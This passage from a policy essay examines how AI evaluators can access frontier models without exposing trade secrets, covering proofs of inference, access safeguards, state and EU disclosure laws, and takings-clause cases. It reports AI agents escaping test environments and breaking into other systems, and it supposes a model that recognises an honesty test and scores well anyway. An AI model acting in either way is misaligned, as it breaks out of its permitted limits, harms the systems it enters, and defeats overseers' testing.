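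2. **Answer.** The evaluator sends the inputs 2 and 1. The developer replies with the model's answer, 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9. It also combines the masks in the same way and sends the result, 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.
3. **Check.** The evaluator raises each published number to the power of its input and multiplies them: 16<sup>2</sup> × 4<sup>1</sup> = 1,024, which leaves 12 after division by 23. She then works out 2<sup>9</sup> × 3<sup>7</sup> = 1,119,744, which also leaves 12. The remainders match, so she accepts the answer.

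If the developer had claimed the answer was 10, the second remainder would have been 1 and the check would have failed. The evaluator still doesn't know the weights, because weights of 4 and 1, with masks of 0 and 7, would have produced the same numbers at every step.

With numbers this small, a dishonest developer could find a false mask by trial and error (for example, an answer of 10 would pass with a combined mask of 11). Real systems use numbers so large that no computer could search through them all.

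The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer does, but the answer reveals that twice the first weight plus the second makes 9. One more well-chosen question would give the evaluator both weights. Nobody could work out billions of weights this way, but a rival can train its own model to imitate a large number of answers, and researchers have extracted part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. A developer may therefore want to limit how many questions an evaluator asks.

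Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to full-sized models. With its prototype, FlashProve, a company can commit to a model and then prove this model produced each response. Users currently can't tell whether a service has secretly switched to a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the response. An evaluator could use such proofs to check that the model on sale has the same weights as the one it tested. Anthropic suggests the proofs could also help enforce rules on the pace of AI development.

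Proofs of this kind have become much faster, although the published figures come from different hardware and aren't strictly comparable.

| System | Model | Speed of proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 2025 preprint | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens per second on one H100 |

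The first two rows come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* and the last from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Attestable's system could handle at most about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Llama 4 Maverick uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so FlashProve's task is easier than the model's size suggests.

At FlashProve's speed, proving a million-token evaluation would take about two and a half hours on one chip, which is practical. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model, so proving every response to every customer would be impractical. A developer could instead prove a random sample. Proving one response in a thousand would add about 7 to 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The evaluator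 would have to choose the sample after the developer had given its answers. Otherwise, the developer could use the right model only when it expected a check.

These proofs protect the weights but not the evaluator's questions, because the developer still runs the model and can read what goes into it. An enclave can hide both, but its users have to trust a chip maker, while a proof depends on mathematics and on software that outsiders can inspect. An evaluator concerned about both secrecy and substitution might want to use proofs and enclaves together.

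### Matching safeguards to access

Most evaluations will continue to use ordinary accounts and interfaces for some time, so developers also need to know which protections suit each kind of access. Hurel and colleagues drew up a matrix in which they rated eight kinds of access against their seven security risks and against "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attacker would find the harm much more difficult to cause without that access.

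The paper lists safeguards by risk, so a developer has to find the risks for a kind of access and then look up the safeguards for each. The table does both steps for the risks the paper rates as high, but includes only some of the safeguards. The paper recommends safeguards for every kind of access, because attackers might use even a low-risk kind to find a way in.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high | Safeguards listed for those risks |
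| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to questions | Getting round the model's safeguards | A fixed period for attacks on the model; agreements on reporting weaknesses |
| Internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Enclaves; systems that block exports; logged sessions |
| Internals, to change | Tampering; getting round the safeguards; weaponisation; access that outlasts the work | A sealed-off area for further training; vetting; accounts that expire |
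| Settings, such as standing instructions | None; four are rated medium, including stolen credentials and accidental exposure | Physical security keys; secure handling |
| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Approval only for those who need it; added noise that hides individual records |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; a duty to report incidents |
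| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the work | Accounts that expire; checklists for closing them |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the work | Physical security keys; accounts that expire |

Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, while questions and evaluation results carry the least. A developer therefore has little excuse for refusing an evaluator who only wants to ask questions. The list of recommended safeguards has no separate entry for tampering, even though tampering is the main danger when an evaluator can change the model.

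The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They measure how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. The matrix leaves out the harm to an evaluator if a developer trains on the evaluator's questions, so it covers only one side of the mutual privacy problem.

### What still needs a human reader

All these methods run a calculation that someone has specified in advance. Suppose the rubber company put its recipe into an enclave, and the hazard analyst added a program to check whether the alarm would sound within the 40-minute limit. She would get a yes-or-no answer, but no hint that the recipe contained an unusual salt.

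An AI evaluator can miss things in the same way. Suppose a model scores well on a private test of honesty, but its chain of thought shows that it recognised the test. If the approved program returns only the score, the evaluator won't know that the model recognised it. The program could also return the chain of thought, but the developer may regard that as a secret and refuse to approve the program. An evaluator who wants to follow up a strange result with a different analysis needs a new program and a new approval. At the pace of the 2024 trial, twenty such rounds would take more than nine hours.

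Much of the evidence about a developer's safety is outside the model. METR examined a survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Nobody would have written a program to look for that particular mistake. If OpenAI's employees warned executives about poor monitoring, an investigator would learn of it from interviews or messages. A proof that a response came from a certain model doesn't show whether anyone acted on the warning.

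An AI model inside an enclave could perhaps read a developer's incident records and report only its findings. It might catch things a fixed program would miss. But the developer and the evaluator would still have to agree on what the model could report, and the evaluator couldn't check a surprising conclusion against the records.

The technical methods are therefore most useful for routine tests. If an evaluator can run these tests without seeing secrets, the developer can limit confidential access to the smaller number of people who need to read documents and talk to staff.

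Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. Their argument is reasonable for a benchmark that fits in an enclave, but less so for an investigation that needs the company's files. In OpenMined's projects up to then, the owner could turn down any question for any reason. Beers and Toner want the law to require companies to cooperate with important research even when the companies would rather refuse. They point to a proposed US law that would make social media companies open their internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation approved.

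## What regulators and legislatures can demand

Outside evaluators have mostly seen what AI developers agreed to show them, and Anthropic could turn down the Commons committee because the committee had only asked. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some safety information. All four let developers keep trade secrets out of what they publish. The laws differ in how much of the withheld material authorities can see and whether anyone can challenge a decision to withhold it.

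| Law | What the authority can require | Who decides what is secret | What the authority must protect | Who can contest a redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and model reports; confidential risk summaries and incident reports | The developer | Reports sent to the state | The state attorney general, by suing |
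| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The developer | Reports sent to the state | The state attorney general, by suing |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer, though the auditor sees the full text | Reports sent to the state, and any audit papers it obtains | The auditor, by criticising it; the attorney general, by suing |
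| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Any information the European Commission needs to check compliance; access to the model | The developer makes the claim, but cannot use it to refuse the Commission | Trade secrets and source code, among other things | The Commission, which can demand the full text; the public, by requesting documents and then going to court |

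Articles about these laws often describe outdated versions. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people. The amended act sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as do the California and Illinois laws.

### California's redaction rule

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased model weights and manage the risks of models used inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

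A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. This list does not include Anthropic's second reason for redacting METR's assessment, which was that the material could speed up other developers. A developer could try to justify such a redaction on public safety grounds, or call the material a trade secret.

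Under SB 53, the developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not specify how detailed the description must be, so a developer might write only, "We have removed two paragraphs on training methods, which are trade secrets," and consider that enough. A chemical company that wants to hide a chemical's name from a plant's neighbours must tell EPA how a competitor could profit from knowing it, and a senior company official must sign the answers. SB 53 does not require a developer to submit evidence for its trade secret claim or any agency to review the claim. This lends some support to Hattingh's concern that developers could avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets.

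The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document." A document with a redaction that was not "necessary" arguably does not comply, so the state attorney general might be able to seek the penalty. To make that case, the attorney general would need to know what was redacted, but the act has no procedure for demanding the full text. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or obtain the text in a lawsuit. A researcher who doubts a redaction can only complain, because nobody but the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

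The state also receives reports that the public does not see. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential channel for sending summaries and incident reports to the office.

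Officials must restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. They may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, with anonymised totals and no trade secrets.

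Martinez points out that the permission to redact covers only published documents, so a developer can't use it to withhold passages from the state. This is of limited help to the state, because the developer writes the summaries itself and can simply leave out a training method. An incident report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a note of whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

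California requires a business to give its chemical inventory to the local agency even if the business believes the inventory contains a trade secret, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. The business must tell the agency about the claim, and the agency must then protect the information. Under California's *Labor Code section 7873*, if an oil refinery goes to court over a trade secret in records that someone has requested, the court must let the requester join the case. When California drafted SB 53, it therefore had its own models for disclosing trade secrets to officials and letting the public contest secrecy claims.

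### Whether California can check what it is told

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that wants more enforceable federal rules for AI, criticises California's SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for having no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The version of the bill that a California State Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

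The lawmakers may have had good reason to start gently. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against prescribing the content of a safety framework, since any tests written into law would soon be outdated. It applies less well to redactions, because a rule letting officials read the full text would not go out of date as models improved.

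In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. The paper describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices officials must make early, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to deal with first.

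The text of SB 53 supports ARI's position on verification more than Carnegie's. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not empower it to inspect a developer, question its staff or test its models. Officials can verify a claim only if they have some other source of evidence. More detailed frameworks would still help, because outsiders can more easily notice when a developer breaks a specific promise than a vague one.

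Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs in government or at companies the law regulates. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but readers may want to consider these moves when judging the report.

### What New York removed and Illinois kept

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's page *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

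The rewritten text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also send summaries of internal risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office can share them with other government bodies and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does, whereas California's officials must consider it.

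The first version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher than the final one. According to Mondaq, it required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, and to undergo an annual independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final act doesn't require audits, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

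Removing the duty to show officials the full text probably matters most for secrecy. Under the final redaction clause, the developer must keep the unredacted information but does not have to show it to anyone. Pozza and colleagues note that the new office can make rules, so it might try to restore some access. A developer would surely object that the legislature had just removed that duty.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes the opposite approach. From 2028, it requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. In return, the developer may require confidentiality, make the auditor read the material on its premises,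 and forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

Of the American AI laws, the Illinois law comes closest to paragraph (p) of the process-safety rule. The developer can't use a trade secret to keep necessary information from its auditor, but can control how the auditor handles it. The Illinois controls are stricter than a confidentiality agreement, and a ban on notes could make the audit worse, because an auditor who has to compare last year's test results with a 200-page framework from memory will miss things. The developer "may" impose such limits to protect its secrets, and the law leaves it to the two sides to work out limits that still permit a proper audit.

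The audit is also narrower than a hazard analysis. The auditor checks whether the developer's internal controls work and whether it has complied with the act, which largely means following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. But the auditor does check compliance with the redaction rule, a job no one has in California or New York. An auditor who finds nothing worth protecting in a redacted passage can report this as a deviation from the law.

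Under the Illinois act, the state sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state. If officials ask for the report, they again get access "with redactions". EPA gets both the complete and the redacted version when a chemical company claims a trade secret. The Illinois act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but they did not explain how.

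A developer can't properly redact information just because it is embarrassing. Suppose an auditor finds that a company skipped a promised test of a model's hacking skills. The company might be able to redact how the test works, but it would struggle to show that concealing its failure to run the test was necessary to protect a trade secret.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

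Levi and colleagues report that Illinois passed the law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers. Federal rules could still replace much of the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, but that Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

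### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers than any of the three states has. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that the act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

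Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies that refuse access or give misleading answers. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty in California would be 0.01 per cent of revenue, which may be less than the company would pay to keep a valuable method secret.

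The act does not list trade secrecy as a ground for refusing a request, but the Commission must handle any trade secrets it receives as Article 78 requires. That article obliges everyone who helps apply the act, including outside experts, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It also requires the authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete data they no longer need.

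Developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to show the AI Office more than they publish. They agree to give the Office their unredacted safety frameworks and a report on each of their riskiest models, redacted only where national security laws require it. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have given state officials similar access.

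Members of the public may be able to challenge the secrecy, though slowly, under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which let anyone ask the Commission for a document it holds. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless a public interest in disclosure outweighs them. Anyone refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court. The Commission would probably refuse most requests for a developer's full model report, but the company's wish for secrecy would not be enough reason to do so.

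### The dispute over Article 78

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the AI Act makes it too easy for companies to withhold information from regulators. He objects that Article 78 lets authorities ask only for data that are "strictly necessary", a term the act does not define, while a company can assert a trade secret with little evidence. The authority may then have to litigate before it sees anything. He also objects that the act has no built-in procedure or deadline for settling such disputes, and that it doesn't properly distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator.

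The wording of Article 78 partly answers this. The article mainly governs what authorities do with information they have obtained, and does not give companies a right to withhold it. It also protects effective enforcement, specifically mentioning inspections, investigations and audits. Gauci himself reads it as requiring that confidentiality must not "prevent or hinder" enforcement. For general-purpose models, Articles 91 and 92 let authorities demand information, and the fines give developers a reason to comply.

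His objection about delay is harder to answer. A developer could argue that its training recipe is not strictly necessary to assess a risk because the Commission can test the finished model. The Commission might well win that argument, but the model can become outdated in the months it takes. Chemical employers' discretion over what is "necessary" causes a similar problem, though the process-safety rule lists the main documents.

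Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they fail, the information would automatically go to the authority in a secure setting. He also proposes secure rooms where experts could examine algorithms, paid for by a levy on the industry. The deadline would help, but the proposal could be stricter, because a regulator bound to secrecy does not need to know whether information is a trade secret before reading it. OSHA's rule gives hazard analysts the information whether or not it is a trade secret, and the Commission could likewise receive it without a waiting period.

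The EU Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a way to handle disputes when someone other than a regulator wants the information. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the check worked, as EU data protection law allows, and the credit-scoring company cited its trade secrets.

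As Gauci explains, the court decided that a company can't refuse such a request merely by citing trade secrets. The company must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The company must also give an intelligible explanation, however complex its algorithm.

The procedure resembles EPA's. The company makes its trade secret claim to a neutral body that can see the secret, and the person who wants the information argues for disclosure without seeing it first. A customer who loses at least knows that someone independent has reviewed the claim.

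Gauci believes the ruling signals a wider presumption in favour of transparency that contradicts Article 78, but that may be reading too much into it. The court was interpreting a person's right to an explanation of a decision about them. Data protection law gives no such right to a researcher who wants to read a developer's safety tests, and the ruling did not create one. The ruling is more useful as evidence that companies and courts can work with confidential review than as a legal basis for demanding AI secrets.

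The Commission's first inquiries may concern a different question, how developers contain and test their models. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

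Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could have strong powers to obtain trade secrets about a released model but very little power over an unreleased one. Developers would not need to claim secrecy for some of their riskiest work, because the Commission could not ask about it. The Commission could reply that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and that a break-in at another company is not just research.

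### Testing that developers can decline

The US government has its own framework for testing frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily and the public can't read the rules. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create the framework. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House on 4 August and did not plan to publish it.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes the government's private framework for reviewing AI models, based on reports and a person familiar with the briefing. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The model should be nearly ready for launch, so the review would not cover earlier versions that staff use inside the company. Officials would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail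 and limit access by the company's own employees. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but the source said officials had not clearly defined either term.

This arrangement protects the developer's secrets well, perhaps better than any other for outside testing, but it gives everyone else very little. Buyers will not know what a government review involved or which models had one, and smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models without knowing what approval means. Critics who want more regulation and critics who want less both object to the secrecy. ARI complained, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

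The government can defend some of the secrecy. If the framework describes which hacking tasks a model must fail, a developer could train the model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn what U.S. officials worry about. The June order allows officials to classify the benchmarking process for reasons like these. But publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the names of the officials in charge would not help anyone pass a test.

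The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the Trump administration's AI testing framework, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then sent a letter declining to produce key documents despite the agreement. Trade secrecy would be a weak reason for withholding the rules themselves, because officials wrote them and no company owns them.

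Officials who leak trade secrets face criminal penalties, and Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* describes another protection that federal law already gives to information companies hand over. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential under the Freedom of Information Act if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

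A developer that submits a model under such an assurance can therefore expect the results to stay secret, even if a rival could not use them. Congress could change this for AI. Baker Botts points out that the National Transportation Safety Board may publish accident data even when they include trade secrets, while the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies make drugs. The Board's rule would suit incident reports from AI developers quite well, and the FDA's would suit training methods.

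A more basic weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

The institute had no statutory power to make developers submit their models. A developer might refuse for an innocent reason, such as a tight release date or security rules in another country, or because it expected a bad result, and the public would have trouble telling which. A legal duty to submit models would remove this doubt. It need not expose any more secrets, because the institute could test the models under the same confidentiality terms.

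### Proposals for compulsory access

Lawmakers have begun to propose such duties. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have fewer grounds than the national security agencies for classifying its files, though moving the work out of those agencies would not automatically make the files public.

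California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. Covering development would address the main gap in rules that apply when a model is released, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would go further than current law. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

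The proposal would require Anthropic and its competitors to provide the kind of access that Anthropic now offers METR voluntarily. At present, a developer that lets evaluators in risks exposing its trade secrets, while a more closed rival avoids that risk. Requiring access from all of them would remove this competitive disadvantage.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Amodei's company could probably meet the rules more easily than most. A company with thousands of employees could easily spare the staff time for a study like METR's, but one with 40 might have to take its best engineers off other work.

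A revenue threshold like the states' $500 million would address much of that problem for access to information, but not all of Sacks's objection. A power to block training gives officials a great deal of discretion, and large companies are usually better than small ones at influencing officials. One can accept the duty to admit evaluators and reject the power to block training, because an evaluator can report a danger without authority to stop the work.

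Compulsory access would not settle disputes like the one over METR's November assessment, in which the evaluator had seen the evidence but the public could not. To settle them, a law would have to have someone other than the developer read the redacted passages and decide whether they need to stay secret. Illinois has an auditor read the passages but not make that decision, and from 2028 its audits should show how often developers' reasons for redacting are sound.

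## Forced publication and the constitutional protection of trade secrets

California, New York and Illinois all let frontier developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A state that withdrew this permission could face a claim under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this requirement.

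Forced publication is much more likely than controlled disclosure to raise the question whether the owner must be paid, because publication destroys a trade secret that controlled disclosure would preserve.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes two ways a company can show that a regulation takes its property. A regulation that wipes out the property's whole economic value is a "per se" taking. Otherwise, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets a reasonable investment-backed expectation, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser admits that the meaning of "character" is often mysterious. An investment-backed expectation is what the owner could reasonably count on when it spent the money or handed over the information.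 The Court decided most of the Monsanto case on this factor.

### Monsanto's three sets of data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the government and submit test data. In 1978 Congress allowed EPA to disclose health, safety and environmental data to the public, even if this revealed trade secrets, but not to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the submitter agreed. Congress also gave EPA more freedom to rely on one company's data when judging a later company's application, which saved the later company from repeating the tests. Monsanto sued over both powers, and a trial court barred EPA from using them.

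The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at the time | Could publication or use by EPA be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | Silent on whether EPA could publish health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a rival's application without consent | Yes, under certain conditions |
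| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish most health and safety data, and use data for rivals after ten years | No |

To claim protection for its earliest data, Monsanto pointed to a general criminal law against officials disclosing trade secrets without authority. The Court said this law was "not a guarantee of confidentiality". It reasoned that the public had long worried about pesticides, so Monsanto should have known that the government might one day decide to publish the data. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. In her opinion, available from the O'Connor Institute, she objected that the majority relied on "some evidence" that officials commonly used one applicant's data to judge another's, without settling what companies knew at the time.

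Congress had made an explicit promise in the middle period, so Monsanto could have a claim if EPA broke it, but only if the data were trade secrets, Monsanto had marked them as such, and the law's arbitration process paid too little for the loss.

From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could choose either to submit its data and sell the pesticide or to keep the data and not sell it. The Court held that such an arrangement is not a taking if the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The same study could therefore have more protection if Monsanto had submitted it in 1975 than in 1971 or 1979.

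The Court overturned the trial court's ban (Hattingh mistakenly writes that it struck down part of the law). EPA could publish because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. The Constitution allows this kind of publication but requires the government to pay for it. The compensation could be enormous for a training method that gives a frontier developer its lead.

### The cigarette recipes

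Massachusetts passed a law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down the law. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought that publishing a secret formula is a per se taking because it destroys the property completely. The other thought that the total-destruction rule should apply only to land, but that the Massachusetts law was still a taking under the three-factor test. A later court can follow either judge or neither, so the decision is of limited use in predicting how a court would rule on another disclosure law.

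A state law that forces publication may be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than the federal law was in 1984. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, and Musser gives this as the reason its whole statute was struck down.

The decision also broadened the idea of a reasonable expectation. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but as Hattingh explains, the court inferred the expectation from a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Monsanto's earliest data, where the law's silence was not enough to create such an expectation. One possible difference is that Monsanto submitted its data to get a registration, while the tobacco companies were already selling cigarettes.

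### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 is a test of how these ideas apply to AI. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. The law applies to models released since January 2022 and, unlike the frontier safety laws, has no exemption for trade secrets.

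xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day. It set out its case in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to block enforcement of the law while the case continued. It made three claims:

- **Taking.** The law destroys xAI's trade secrets without compensation, and is a taking under either test. xAI began investing in early 2023, almost a year before a legislator introduced the bill.
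- **Speech.** The law forces xAI to say things it would rather not say, which violates the First Amendment.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset", and a company can't tell whether its summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

xAI gives legal data as an example of what it fears. Every developer might train on the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could answer legal questions better. If it had to name the source, its rivals would go and get the same data. xAI also argues that consumers care how a model performs, so competitors would be the main readers of the summaries.

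xAI concludes from this that the law serves no valid public purpose. That argument is difficult to make after Monsanto, in which the Supreme Court accepted EPA's use of one company's data to help another. The Court did so because Congress wanted to avoid wasteful repetition and bring products to market sooner, even though later applicants might benefit most directly.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the takings claim because a company can say that it filters its data without revealing its filtering method. Hattingh also knows of no successful per se takings claim over a trade secret, apparently not counting one judge's reasoning in the tobacco case. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, as registration was for Monsanto. That argument is weaker for models released before the law existed,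 because their developers can no longer choose not to release them.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he agreed xAI faced a credible risk of enforcement and could bring the case, but found it unlikely to win on any of the three claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had explained why data can be valuable to AI companies in general, but had not alleged that its own sources or cleaning methods were unusual. *Trade Secrets 2026*, by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), reports that he did accept that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets.

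This meant xAI had to describe its secrets to protect them, but courts can receive such details under seal.

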